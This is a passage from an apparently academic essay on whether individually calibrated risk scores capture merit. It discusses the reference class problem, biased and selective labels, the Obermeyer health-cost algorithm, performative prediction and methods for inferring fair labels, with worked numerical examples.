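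| What the bank has on file | Borrowers who match | Number who repay | Her p\*(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She applied for a loan | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 |
| She has also never missed a payment | 500 | 400 | 0.8 |
| She is also self-employed | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Everything about her | only herself | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

The florist is the same person in every row. Each value is correct for the features used in that row, so a model could give her 0.5, 0.8 or 0.6 and be individually calibrated each time. In the last row, no other borrower shares her features, so the only outcome to count is whether she repays.

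If the bank kept adding relevant facts, its probability estimate for a person might converge on a fixed value. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, calls that value the "deep" risk and sees little evidence that it exists. Such evidence would be hard to gather, because fewer people match on every fact as the bank adds more of them. Even for a coin toss, enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air might make the result predictable, and the deep probability would then be 0 or 1. Dawid doubts that anyone means information that detailed, but admits that it is hard to say how detailed it should be.

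### Counting similar people

The simplest account treats a probability as a frequency. The florist's 0.8 is then the share of people with spotless payment records who repay. Dawid calls such accounts "groupist", because the probability belongs to a set of people, and contrasts them with "individualist" accounts, where it belongs to the single case. On a groupist account, the florist has no probability until we put her in a set. Philosophers call this set her reference class, and they call the difficulty of choosing it the reference class problem.

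Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended but only ten paid for. One of the 1,000 is Alfred, a Canadian and a former Boy Scout. Nine of the ten former Scouts present paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. The probability that Alfred failed to pay is therefore 0.99 if we treat him as a spectator, 0.1 as a former Scout and 0.33 as a Canadian. We would like to look at Canadian former Scouts, but Alfred is the only one. (These particular numbers happen to clear him. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so one of the payers was both, and that must be Alfred. None of the three frequencies reveals this.)

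### A tendency or a degree of belief

The merit-based view would be easier to defend if the probability belonged to the florist herself. Karl Popper proposed something like this in 1959. He described a propensity as a tendency in the situation, much as arsenic has a tendency to kill anyone who swallows it. If the florist has a propensity of 0.8 to repay, a score of 0.6 is wrong, whatever the bank has on file.

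Dawid notes that propensity theorists say little about how to find a propensity except by looking at frequencies, and even a person's own frequencies can mislead. He imagines a student, Karl, who can resit a statistics exam as often as he likes. Each pass raises Karl's confidence and each failure lowers it. Dawid models this with an urn that starts with one red ball for a pass and one green ball for a failure. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The chance of red on the first draw is one half, but the long-run share of red draws is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. If Karl ends up passing 90 per cent of the time, that rate is a result of early luck, and we can't infer his chance on the first attempt from it. Dawid sees the same problem with criminal records, since committing one offence may make the next more likely.

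On another individualist account, 0.8 describes the bank's own uncertainty. A probability is a degree of belief, usually measured by the odds at which someone would bet. No probability is unknown, since a bank can always ask itself how it would bet. But this makes individual calibration far too easy, because a bank that sincerely believed, without any basis, that women rarely repay would be giving women the right scores.

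So beliefs need some outside constraint. In 1937, Bruno de Finetti proved a result that connects them with frequencies. Suppose a bank can't tell its borrowers apart, so the order in which it meets them makes no difference to it. It must then believe that the share who repay will settle at some value in the long run, and if it learned that value, it should use it as each borrower's probability of repaying. But once the bank can tell borrowers apart, for example by learning that the florist has never missed a payment, the overall frequency is no longer the right probability for her, and the bank has to decide again whom to compare her with.

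Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem arises whichever account of probability one adopts. He finds versions of it in propensity, belief and several other accounts, although people usually regard it as fatal only to frequency accounts. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues similarly that replacing propensities with beliefs doesn't help with judgements about individual cases, because the hard question is which objective facts should constrain the beliefs.

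### Working back from individuals to groups

Dawid finds no fully satisfactory way to get from groups to individuals, so he starts from individuals instead. He lets a forecaster give each person a probability by any method, then checks the probabilities against what happens in groups.

Overall calibration is too weak a check. If it rains only on odd days, a forecaster who announces a 50 per cent chance every day is calibrated overall, even though it always rains on odd days. Dawid therefore requires calibration on every subset of cases that someone could pick out using only the forecaster's own information. Using any other information would be unfair to the forecaster.

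If two forecasters use the same information and both pass every such check, their forecasts must get closer together as the sequence of cases continues indefinitely. There is therefore essentially only one right set of forecasts, even though the argument doesn't assume that true probabilities exist.

The result guarantees little about the florist's own score because it concerns an infinite sequence. In such a sequence, the bank could change her score from 0.8 to 0.1 and still pass every check. There is also no general method for producing forecasts that are sure to pass. The right forecasts also depend on the information available. If one bank correctly gives a group of people 0.8, a bank with the same information and more will give them scores that vary from person to person but average 0.8.

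Dawid concludes that objective individual risks don't exist, but he doesn't want to abandon the phrase. To assess a prisoner up for parole, he would use everything he knew about the man to state the odds at which he would bet. Other people could decide how far to trust him from his record on many earlier forecasts. That record would give the parole board a reason to listen to him, but it wouldn't give the prisoner a number to check his own score against.

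### A number that comes from a model

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, which combines a choice of which facts about a situation to keep with a rule that turns those facts into a number. Choosing a reference class only settles which facts to keep. Two insurers may both describe a man as a consumptive Englishman aged 50 and still give him different chances of reaching 61 because they use different mortality tables.

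He applies this even to roulette, where the probabilities look like physical facts about the wheel. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted outcomes better than the usual odds did, and they used it in casinos. The usual odds looked objective only because most people had no way to improve on them.

The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 per cent. Dawid traces the figure to a testing company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in either of two genes. He asks whether she was right to treat it as her own risk. Höltgen says she was, provided we remember that someone constructed the number, like every other probability, with a particular method.

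For Höltgen, probabilities are useful because they tell us how many events to expect. Predictions for a set of events are calibrated, in his sense, if they add up to the number that occur:

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_n = y₁ + y₂ + … + y_n.

Suppose a bank gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default. If it makes 100 loans with scores that average 0.9, and the scores are calibrated on this set, 90 borrowers repay, 10 default, and the bank earns 90 − 30 = 60. The bank can predict this total without knowing who will default, and the prediction is the same whether all 100 borrowers have a score of 0.9 or half have 0.95 and half 0.85.

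Höltgen therefore thinks that the reference class problem isn't really a problem, because people can choose whichever method they expect to be calibrated on the sets they care about. This works well for a bank with thousands of loans. It is less help to someone like Jolie, who has to make one grave decision, and Höltgen accepts that calibration on so small a set is too much to hope for. The bank and the florist may also care about different sets. The bank may be content with scores that are calibrated over all its borrowers, while the florist would like them to be calibrated over self-employed women with spotless records.

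Höltgen takes no position on whether the world is deterministic. He argues that even if quantum physics involves real chances, nobody could work out what they imply for something as ordinary as a coin toss, and those chances might differ greatly from any prediction we could make. This doesn't prove that propensities are unreal, so someone who believes in them can accept the argument and still say that the florist has one.

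### What does Emily's score mean?

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that group calibration doesn't make a score mean the same thing for everyone, though many writers defend it on that ground.

She imagines Emily, a white woman aged 20 with a risk score of 8, which is supposed to mean an 80 per cent chance of the outcome. Everyone in the example is black or white, 20 or 35, and male or female. The eight combinations are equally common among people who score 8. The tool is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together, but not by sex. Her figures imply the following rates.

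| People with a score of 8 | Share who have the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| People aged 20 | 80% |
| White people aged 20 | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women | 65% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

Emily belongs to all six groups. If the score is calibrated by race, 80 per cent of white people who score 8 have the outcome. We can conclude that Emily's own chance is 80 per cent only if we assume that race is the right reference class for her, and calibration doesn't support that assumption. If race were the right class, learning that she is a woman should not change our estimate. The score would mean the same thing for everyone only if race were the right class for every person who scores 8.

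Hu argues that we can't avoid the choice by demanding calibration in every group, because only a perfect predictor could achieve this. Any other predictor will be miscalibrated on the group of people it got wrong. Finding the right reference class for each person wouldn't help either, because we could then look up everyone's probability directly and would no longer need calibration to know what the scores mean.

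Hu finds it hard to say what a defender would mean by the weaker claim that calibrated scores mean the same thing only on average for each group, because a tool scores individuals, not groups. She also thinks this claim gives little comfort to a person who wants to know whether her own score is right. She makes the same complaint about Eva's base rate tracking. He says it's unfair to treat white applicants as much safer than black ones if their default rates are similar, but this supports a claim about two particular applicants only if race is the right reference class for both.

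### Fair relative to the information on file

A more promising defence is that fairness only requires the bank to use the information it has as well as possible, not to find a person's one real probability. On this view, if Emily's race, age and sex are all on file, her score should be 0.7, because the other five rates are averages that include people the bank can distinguish from her.

The defence also greatly weakens Hu's claim about perfect predictors. Borrowers who default after a correct score of 0.9 have, as a group, a repayment rate of zero, so 0.9 is miscalibrated for them, but nobody could have identified them before the loans fell due. Dawid's rule excludes such groups. If we count only groups that someone could identify from the features, p\*(x) is calibrated on all of them without predicting anyone's outcome perfectly. With rich records, however, the finest of these groups contains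 a single person, and p\*(x) becomes very hard to learn.

Hu anticipates part of this defence. She says that limited information may force a bank to settle on some reference class, but that this doesn't make it a good one. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (Garg, Kim and Reingold, 2019) shows how much this matters with the example of a lender that wants borrowers with at least a 0.7 chance of repaying. The lender's information about group A is so good that every member gets a correct score of 0 or 1. It knows nothing useful about the members of group B, half of whom will repay, so it gives them all 0.5. The scores are calibrated in both groups, and each is correct relative to what the lender knows. Yet the lender accepts every member of A who will repay and nobody from B, even though the two groups may be exactly alike.

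The obvious remedy is to learn more about group B. Garg and colleagues study what happens when calibrated scores become finer. One set of calibrated scores refines another if, among the people with any old score v, the new scores average v. The florist's bank does this twice. It first splits 0.5 into 0.8 and 0.2 by payment record. It then splits the 500 people at 0.8 into 100 self-employed people at 0.6 and 400 others at 0.85. Garg and colleagues measure how informative calibrated scores are with

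I(f) = 1 − 4 · average of f(x)(1 − f(x)),

which is 0 if everybody gets 0.5 and 1 if every score is a correct 0 or 1. In the florist's case it rises from 0 to 0.36 and then to 0.38.

They prove that if a lender makes a fixed number of loans, all to the people with the highest scores, refining the scores can never lower the share of loans repaid or the share of good borrowers who get a loan, and can never raise the share of bad borrowers who get one. If the lender has money for 400 loans among 1,000 such applicants and draws lots to break ties, we expect the following results.

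| Scores | Loans repaid, out of 400 | Good borrowers who get a loan | Bad borrowers who get a loan | Florist's chance of a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 200 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 320 | 64% | 16% | 80% |
| 0.85, 0.6 or 0.2 | 340 | 68% | 12% | 0% |

Each improvement in the information gives better results for the pool as a whole, but the first one helps the florist and the next one makes her lose the loan. If she is one of the 60 self-employed people who would have repaid, her earlier score of 0.8 was closer to the truth than her new score of 0.6. More detailed information brings scores closer to the outcomes on average, but not necessarily for each person.

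The same can happen to groups. Garg and colleagues warn that refined scores may reduce the number of loans to a minority by showing that fewer of its members qualify than the lender had thought. Scores that are finer for the whole population can also lose all the information they contained about one group, so the refinement has to hold within each group separately.

For relative accuracy to count as fairness, we also need a rule about what information the bank must gather. Dawid says that a forecaster with access to deeper information should use it, but he also sees a case for using only a few simple characteristics, since forecasts from detailed files are harder to get right. He suggests that a statute could list the characteristics for courts to use, with a right of appeal for people whose case is unusual in a relevant way. This arrangement is sensible, but lawmakers would then be choosing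 the information that each person's fair score depends on.

They might also want to know why a lender's scores for a minority are vague. The group's members may be harder to predict, or the lender may just have worse records on them. Garg and colleagues point out that data can't confirm the first explanation, though someone can refute it by finding a better predictor.

### Charging people their expected claims

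Insurers who want actuarially fair premiums face the same problem, since such a premium has to equal the insured person's expected claims. If every claim costs c, and p\*(x) is now the chance of a claim, the fair premium is

c · p\*(x),

leaving aside the insurer's expenses and profit. This is individual calibration with a price attached.

Hu discusses an example, originally Eva's, in which drivers are young or old and have good or bad credit. Young drivers have a 3/80 chance of an accident whatever their credit, while old drivers have a 1/40 chance with good credit and a 1/20 chance with bad credit. Suppose the four kinds of driver are equally common, each accident costs $10,000, and the insurer looks only at credit.

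| Driver | Expected claims | Premium from credit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | $375 | $312.50 |
| Young, bad credit | $375 | $437.50 |
| Old, good credit | $250 | $312.50 |
| Old, bad credit | $500 | $437.50 |

Each premium equals the average claims of the people who pay it, so the insurer breaks even and can call both premiums actuarially fair. But young drivers with bad credit pay $125 more than other young drivers who have just as many accidents. Hu thinks it unfair to judge young drivers by a factor that predicts accidents only among old ones. If the insurer adds age to its records, it will charge all young drivers $375, old drivers with good credit $250 and old drivers with bad credit $500, and these premiums are fair until it learns something else. If it knew everything, it might charge $10,000 to the people who were going to crash and nothing to anyone else, which would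 no longer be insurance.

Suppose a young driver insists that her expected claims are $250. At the end of the year she has cost the insurer either nothing or $10,000, and either result is consistent with both her figure and the insurer's. The insurer would need about 900 years of her driving, with her risk unchanged throughout, to tell a 3.75 per cent chance of an accident from a 2.5 per cent chance with reasonable confidence. It can easily observe 900 young drivers for one year, but that tests only their average risk. She also may not know whom the insurer has compared her with. Baumann (2025) notes in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that insurers using personalised pricing models tell customers only the final result.

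In criminal justice, too, a group's average doesn't reveal each member's risk. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) treats a group's risk as the average of its members' individual risks, which needn't be observable. One of its examples is a sample of 116 offenders in the fifth category of a violence-risk tool, 35 per cent of whom reoffended. Each of them might have had a risk of about 0.35, or 41 might have been certain to reoffend and the other 75 certain not to. The outcomes would look the same either way, so the 35 per cent figure is good evidence about the category but can't establish any one member's risk. An insurer's claims records have the same limitation, so an insurer can only show that a premium is actuarially fair for a class of customers.

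### Versions of the view that survive

How much of the merit-based view remains depends on what we take a probability to be.

| Account of probability | What a fair score has to match | What remains of the view |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | The rate in a chosen reference class | Calibration for that class |
| Propensity | A tendency in the person's own situation | All of it, as an ideal that nobody can check |
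| Degree of belief | What the scorer believes | A duty to form beliefs carefully |
| Dawid's forecasts | The right forecast for a given body of information | A standard for long series of people, plus a rule about what information to use |
| Product of a model | Nothing outside the model | Calibration on sets of people that somebody has chosen |

Bothmann and colleagues need something like propensities because they measure scores against a probability that belongs to the person. This is awkward if the world is deterministic, because every propensity is then 0 or 1 and a score of 0.9 is at least slightly unfair to everyone who gets it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues don't need propensities, since their p\* is relative to the algorithm's information.

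The version relative to information is the easiest to defend, because a bank could in principle do everything it requires. But it changes what a rejected applicant can complain about. The florist can't say that the bank got her real probability wrong, since neither of them can know it. Her complaint has to be that the bank had, or could easily have obtained, another fact about her, and that people of whom this fact is true repay more often than her score implies. The bank can check that complaint against its records if enough other people share the fact.

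## Does the recorded label measure merit?

A bank that checks its scores against its records learns only how well the two match. That is enough for merit-based fairness if the label records the quality on which the bank is supposed to judge people. But the label may record something else, it may be missing for some people, and the score may change the label.

### Two beliefs about what data show

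Friedler and colleagues use the example of a college that wants to admit students with grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal. Nobody can observe grit directly, so the college has to rely on something like a questionnaire score. They place grit in the "construct space", which contains the qualities that ought to determine the decision, and the score in the "observed space", which contains the measurements. They focus mainly on features, but a label can also differ from the quality it stands for.

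Getting from measurements to qualities takes an assumption, and Friedler and colleagues describe two that people commonly make. One is "what you see is what you get": the measurements preserve the differences between people. For any two people,

|distance between their qualities − distance between their measurements| ≤ ε,

where ε is a very small number such as 0.01. If this holds, a college that treats similar measurements similarly also treats similar people similarly.

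The rival assumption, "we're all equal", is that every group has nearly the same distribution of the relevant qualities. If so, any large gap between the groups' measurements must come from errors in measurement, and the college can avoid discrimination by giving each group the same distribution of results. Some people believe the assumption is factually true. Others think that the groups do differ, but for reasons outside their members' control, such as poor schools, and that the college should treat them as equal anyway. This second version is a moral position, so data can't refute it.

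A method that is right under one assumption can be wrong under the other. If the measurements are biased against a group, treating similar measurements similarly passes the bias on. If the groups really differ, equalising their results makes some people do worse than less able members of another group. The merit-based view normally assumes "what you see is what you get", because it treats the probability of the recorded label as merit.

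### Equal offending, unequal records

Suppose 30 per cent of the people in each of two equally large groups reoffend. The police catch 90 per cent of the reoffenders in group A but only 50 per cent of those in group B, and they never arrest an innocent person. The label is whether the police recorded an offence, so

P(recorded offence) = P(offence) × P(detection, given an offence).

If nothing else on file helps to predict an arrest, a perfect model of the record gives everyone in group A a score of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and everyone in group B a score of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. These scores are individually calibrated for the recorded label. But a court that supervises everyone with a score above 0.2 will supervise all of group A and nobody in group B, although the two groups behave identically.

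The scores can also rank people in the wrong order. Suppose a member of group B has a 0.5 probability of reoffending and a member of group A has a 0.3 probability. A model that gives each person's exact probability of being recorded as reoffending would score them 0.25 and 0.27, respectively, so the person less likely to reoffend would get the higher score.

Giving a model more information can move its scores further from the true probabilities. A model that doesn't know people's groups gives everyone a score of 0.21. This is too low, but it treats the groups alike, and its mean squared distance from the true 0.3 is 0.0081. The distance is 0.0117 for the model that uses the group. Garg and colleagues proved that more informative calibrated scores lead to better selections, but they judge selections by the label in the data, and in this example the extra information is partly about the police.

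The records can't reveal what went wrong, because many different worlds would produce them.

| Possible world | Offending in A | Detection in A | Offending in B | Detection in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal offending | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Equal detection | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Complete records | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Equal offending at a higher rate | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.28 |

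In every row the recorded rates are 0.27 and 0.15, and a larger sample would only estimate them more precisely. If the court assumes that the groups offend equally, it can infer that detection is 1.8 times as high in group A and put both groups on the same scale. It still can't tell whether the shared rate is 0.27, 0.54 or 1. A survey of victims might supply the missing number, but then the court has to assume that victims report offences by both groups equally often.

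### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

In the detection example, nobody can observe the true offending, but in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) could compare a real algorithm's label with separate evidence about the quality it stood for. American health systems were using the algorithm to find patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year.

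The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not her race, to predict her medical costs in the next. At the hospital in the study, patients at or above the 97th percentile of the scores qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The hospital wanted to find sick patients, but the label the algorithm predicted was medical costs.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The scores predicted spending about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same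 score.

The two findings are compatible because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so an accurate forecast of spending understated Black patients' illness. Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that poorer patients may still struggle with transport, work or childcare, and that mistrust and doctors' prejudices can reduce the care Black patients receive.

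To estimate the effect on the programme, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses that year, which no model could have known in advance. A fairer comparison is between three models they trained on the same kind of data, changing only the label.

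| What the model predicts | Black share of the 3% with the highest scores | Share of all costs in that 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in that 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but all three did reasonably well on every outcome. Accuracy alone could therefore have justified any of the three labels, even though the model trained on one selected nearly twice as large a share of Black patients as the model trained on another. Doctors corrected very little of the difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

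The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

The paper did not name the product. On the day the paper appeared, MLex's *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019) identified the product as Impact Pro, made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum, and reported that two state officials had written to the company. According to a news account in the AI Incident Database, the regulators wanted Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study.

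Later researchers turned the case into a routine check. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Answering it takes judgement because, as *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues, cost would have passed conventional tests of validity as a reliable and well-measured label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a statistical method for comparing candidate labels using small samples, in this case 1,024 patients. The method only works for labels that somebody has already recorded.

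The number of chronic conditions is a better label than cost, but using it still requires assuming that doctors diagnose Black and White patients' illnesses equally well. A patient's file lists a condition only if a doctor has diagnosed it, and the Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than the White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9). If doctors missed more of the Black patients' illnesses, the count of conditions also understated how ill they were. The hospital also assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme, and neither costs nor diagnoses can show whether that is true.

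### Missing outcomes

Researchers call labels selective when earlier decisions determine whose labels exist, as when a bank sees repayments only from the people it lent to. Courts similarly can't observe whether the defendants they detain would have offended if released, and recording "no offence" for them would make the people judges feared most look safe. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, point out that tests of calibration and error rates also need outcomes for people who were refused. The tests can therefore be done properly only when outcomes are observed independently of the decision, for example after treatment is assigned at random.

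Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical files. A loan officer interviews them all, learns things she doesn't write down, and approves 600. Of these, 540 repay. A model that learns from the approved loans will give the next applicant with the same file a score of 0.9. That is too high if the officer was good at spotting bad risks, and it could be too low if she turned good applicants away out of prejudice.

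Without further assumptions, the bank can only put bounds on the probability. If a is the share of applicants approved and r is the share of those who repay, then

a · r ≤ p\*(x) ≤ a · r + (1 − a).

The lower bound is 0.54, the repayment rate if everyone refused would have defaulted, and the upper bound is 0.94, the rate if they would all have repaid. The repayment rate of these 1,000 people is certain to lie within these bounds, but a bank with a cut-off of 0.75 can't decide what to do from them.

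The bank could narrow the range of possible values for p\*(x) by lending to some refused applicants at random. Suppose it lends to 50 of the 400 and 20 repay. It can then estimate that 40 per cent of the refused applicants would have repaid, and that p\*(x) is about 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70, give or take five percentage points. If a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, the 20 repaid loans earn 20 units and the 30 defaults lose 90. A court would find it much harder to justify randomly releasing defendants whom its judges consider dangerous.

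Differences between officers can sometimes replace the lottery. Suppose chance decides which officer sees each applicant, and a more lenient colleague approves 900 out of 1,000 similar people, 660 of whom repay. Her decisions give bounds of 0.66 and 0.76, a much narrower range that still includes the cut-off. The bank can conclude that the 300 extra people she approved repaid 40 per cent of the time (660 − 540 = 120) only if she would have approved everybody whom the stricter officer approved. The bank can't check that, because no applicant saw both officers.

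Random assignment lets the bank replace an assumption about the officer's judgement with one it can enforce, that the lottery was fair. But to use the result next year, the bank must still assume that next year's applicants will resemble this year's.

Some labels cannot be observed even in a perfect experiment. If merit means how much a person would benefit from treatment, as it should for the hospital's programme, measuring it requires two outcomes for each person, one with the treatment and one without, and only one of them happens. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, study job training and similar programmes. They call people responders if they would succeed with the programme and fail without it. Since nobody can observe who the responders are, we can't directly measure what share of each group's responders a programme reaches.

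Suppose a large trial finds that 50 per cent of people find a job with training and 30 per cent find one without it. It could be that 20 per cent are responders and training harms nobody. It could also be that 50 per cent are responders and another 30 per cent would have found a job without training but fail to find one with it. The trial's results would be the same in both cases. Kallus and Zhou prove that error rates among responders are identifiable if the treatment never harms anyone, and they derive bounds for cases where it harms some people. The assumption of no harm is reasonable for many kinds of help, but as they acknowledge, no data can test it.

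### When the score changes the outcome

A prediction is performative if making it and acting on it changes the probability of the predicted outcome. Suppose a bank offers a low interest rate to everyone with a score of at least 0.75 and a high rate to everyone else. One applicant would repay with probability 0.85 at the low rate but 0.65 at the high rate, because the higher payments would be harder to meet.

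If the bank gives her a score of 0.85, she gets the low rate and her probability of repaying is 0.85. If it gives her 0.65, she gets the high rate and her probability of repaying is 0.65. Either score is exactly right once the bank has acted on it. A bank could therefore give 0.85 to men and 0.65 to women in the same position, and its scores would still be individually calibrated for the outcomes that followed.

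Acting on a score can also make it wrong. Suppose a school gives a tutor to every student whose predicted chance of dropping out is above 0.5, and one student's chance is 0.6 without a tutor and 0.3 with one. Any score above 0.5 gets her a tutor and lowers her true probability to 0.3, while any other score leaves it at 0.6, so no score is correct after the school has acted on it.

The phrase "true probability" is therefore incomplete until we say what will happen to the person. For each action a that the bank could take, there is a separate number,

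p\*(x, a) = the probability that Y = 1 for people with features x if the bank does a.

The merit-based view could define merit as a person's probability of repaying under whatever action their score leads to, but by that definition the biased bank's scores are perfect. It could instead use the probability under one standard treatment for everybody, or under the best terms the bank could afford to offer. Either choice would prevent the bank from creating the difference that it then calls merit. But someone has to choose the treatment, and they can't determine which one is fair from repayment data.

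Estimating p\*(x, a) also requires more than estimating p\*(x), because the bank needs to know how people at the high rate would have behaved at the low one. To find out, it can set rates at random among applicants with the same file, or it can assume that past borrowers with the same file were alike in every other relevant way, whatever rate they paid. That assumption is false if officers gave better rates to people who impressed them in an interview, and the bank can't tell from the files whether they did.

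### Modelling a fair label

If a recorded label is biased and nobody has a better one, a statistician can treat the fair label as a hidden variable and try to infer it. Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions*, assume that each person has a hidden fair label and that some process has altered it, with different error rates for different groups. They make two assumptions about it:

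- The fair label is independent of the group, so every group has the same share of positive labels.
- Given the fair label and the group, the recorded label is independent of the other features.

Choi and colleagues need the second condition because, without it, a hidden label unrelated to anyone's features, like a coin toss, can fit the data as well as the fair label does. The condition lets the features affect the recorded label only through the hidden label, which ties the hidden label to the features. For arrests, this means the police detect the same share of offences throughout a group. The condition fails if they patrol some of the group's neighbourhoods more heavily than others and neighbourhood is one of the recorded features.

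Choi and colleagues recovered the fair labels in an artificial data set that met these conditions. On real data, they showed that their model fit the records well, but they had no known fair labels to compare with its answers. The method also assumes that "we're all equal" is true. If the groups in the detection example really offended at rates of 0.30 and 0.17, it would still assign them equal rates and attribute the difference to the police.

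### The desert decision rule

Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, don't require the groups to be equal overall. Their recorded label Y is a past decision, such as whether a lender approved an application, not an outcome such as repayment. Behind it they suppose there is a "desert decision" Y\*, the decision the person deserved given her actions, efforts or abilities. They want to find

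τ(x) = P(Y\* = 1 | X = x),

the probability that someone with features x deserved approval. Write A = 1 for the advantaged group and A = 0 for the disadvantaged group, and suppose that X contains one yes-or-no feature Z and other features W. They make three assumptions:

1. Given X, the desert decision Y\* is independent of A.
2. The lender never approves an undeserving member of the disadvantaged group or refuses a deserving member of the advantaged group. Given X, the opposite errors may happen, but not with certainty.
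3. Given A, W and Y\*, the recorded decision Y is independent of Z. Given A and W, however, Y\* does depend on Z.

Z therefore affects what people deserve but not how unfairly the lender treats them. For people with the same W, let α be the share of deserving disadvantaged applicants whom the lender refuses, and β the share of undeserving advantaged applicants whom it approves. With τ₀ and τ₁ for the two values of Z, the approval rates are

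disadvantaged group: τ_z(1 − α)

advantaged group: β + τ_z(1 − β).

Both formulas hold for z = 0 and z = 1, so there are four observed rates and four unknowns. If μ_az is the approval rate in group a when Z = z, the solution is

τ_z = μ₀z(μ₁₁ − μ₁₀) / [ μ₀₁(1 − μ₁₀) − μ₀₀(1 − μ₁₁) ].

Suppose the lender approves these shares of applicants who are alike in W:

| | Z = 0 | Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group | 18% | 30% |
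| Advantaged group | 37% | 55% |

The formula gives τ₀ = 0.18 × 0.18 / 0.108 = 0.3 and τ₁ = 0.30 × 0.18 / 0.108 = 0.5, so α = 0.4 and β = 0.1. The lender refused 40 per cent of the deserving applicants in the disadvantaged group and approved 10 per cent of the undeserving ones in the advantaged group.

If the assumptions hold, τ has everything the merit-based view asks of a score, with Y\* in place of the recorded label. It equals the true probability of Y\* given the features, it is calibrated in both groups, and no other score based on the same information predicts Y\* better. Zhang and colleagues prove that their estimate of τ approaches the truth as the data grow, with an error of order

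n^(−s/(2s + d)),

where n is the number of people, d the number of features in W, and s a measure of how smoothly the unknown functions vary. With s = 2 and two features, halving the error takes about eight times as much data. With ten features it takes about 128 times as much.

They also ran simulations in which they knew Y\*. With 4,000 people, their rule ranked a deserving person above an undeserving one 82 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a standard model trained to predict the recorded decisions. Their rule did much worse than the standard model at predicting those decisions (61 per cent against 77). If the past decisions were unfair, a fair score should look inaccurate when tested against them, so we can't tell from poor accuracy on the record whether the method has failed.

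### How the desert rule could fail

The four approval rates in the table could also have arisen without any unfair decisions by the lender, if members of the advantaged group deserved approval more often because of something that the officers saw and the file omits. This explanation contradicts the first assumption but fits the data exactly. Zhang and colleagues list some patterns that would refute their assumptions, such as a lower approval rate for the advantaged group than for otherwise similar members of the other group. None of those patterns appears here, so the data are not enough to determine whether the lender was biased or well informed.

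Now suppose τ₀, τ₁ and β are as before, but Z affects how the lender discriminates. The lender refuses half of the deserving disadvantaged applicants with Z = 0 but only a quarter of those with Z = 1, perhaps because a strong application is harder to turn down. The approval rates for all disadvantaged applicants become 15 per cent when Z = 0 and 37.5 per cent when Z = 1. The method again fits all four rates perfectly, but its estimates are badly wrong.

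| | Truth | What the method infers |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving, Z = 0 | 30% | 16% |
| Deserving, Z = 1 | 50% | 40% |
| Deserving disadvantaged applicants refused | 50% or 25% | 6% |
| Undeserving advantaged applicants approved | 10% | 25% |

The method has turned discrimination against one group into favouritism towards the other, and it has lowered everyone's score.

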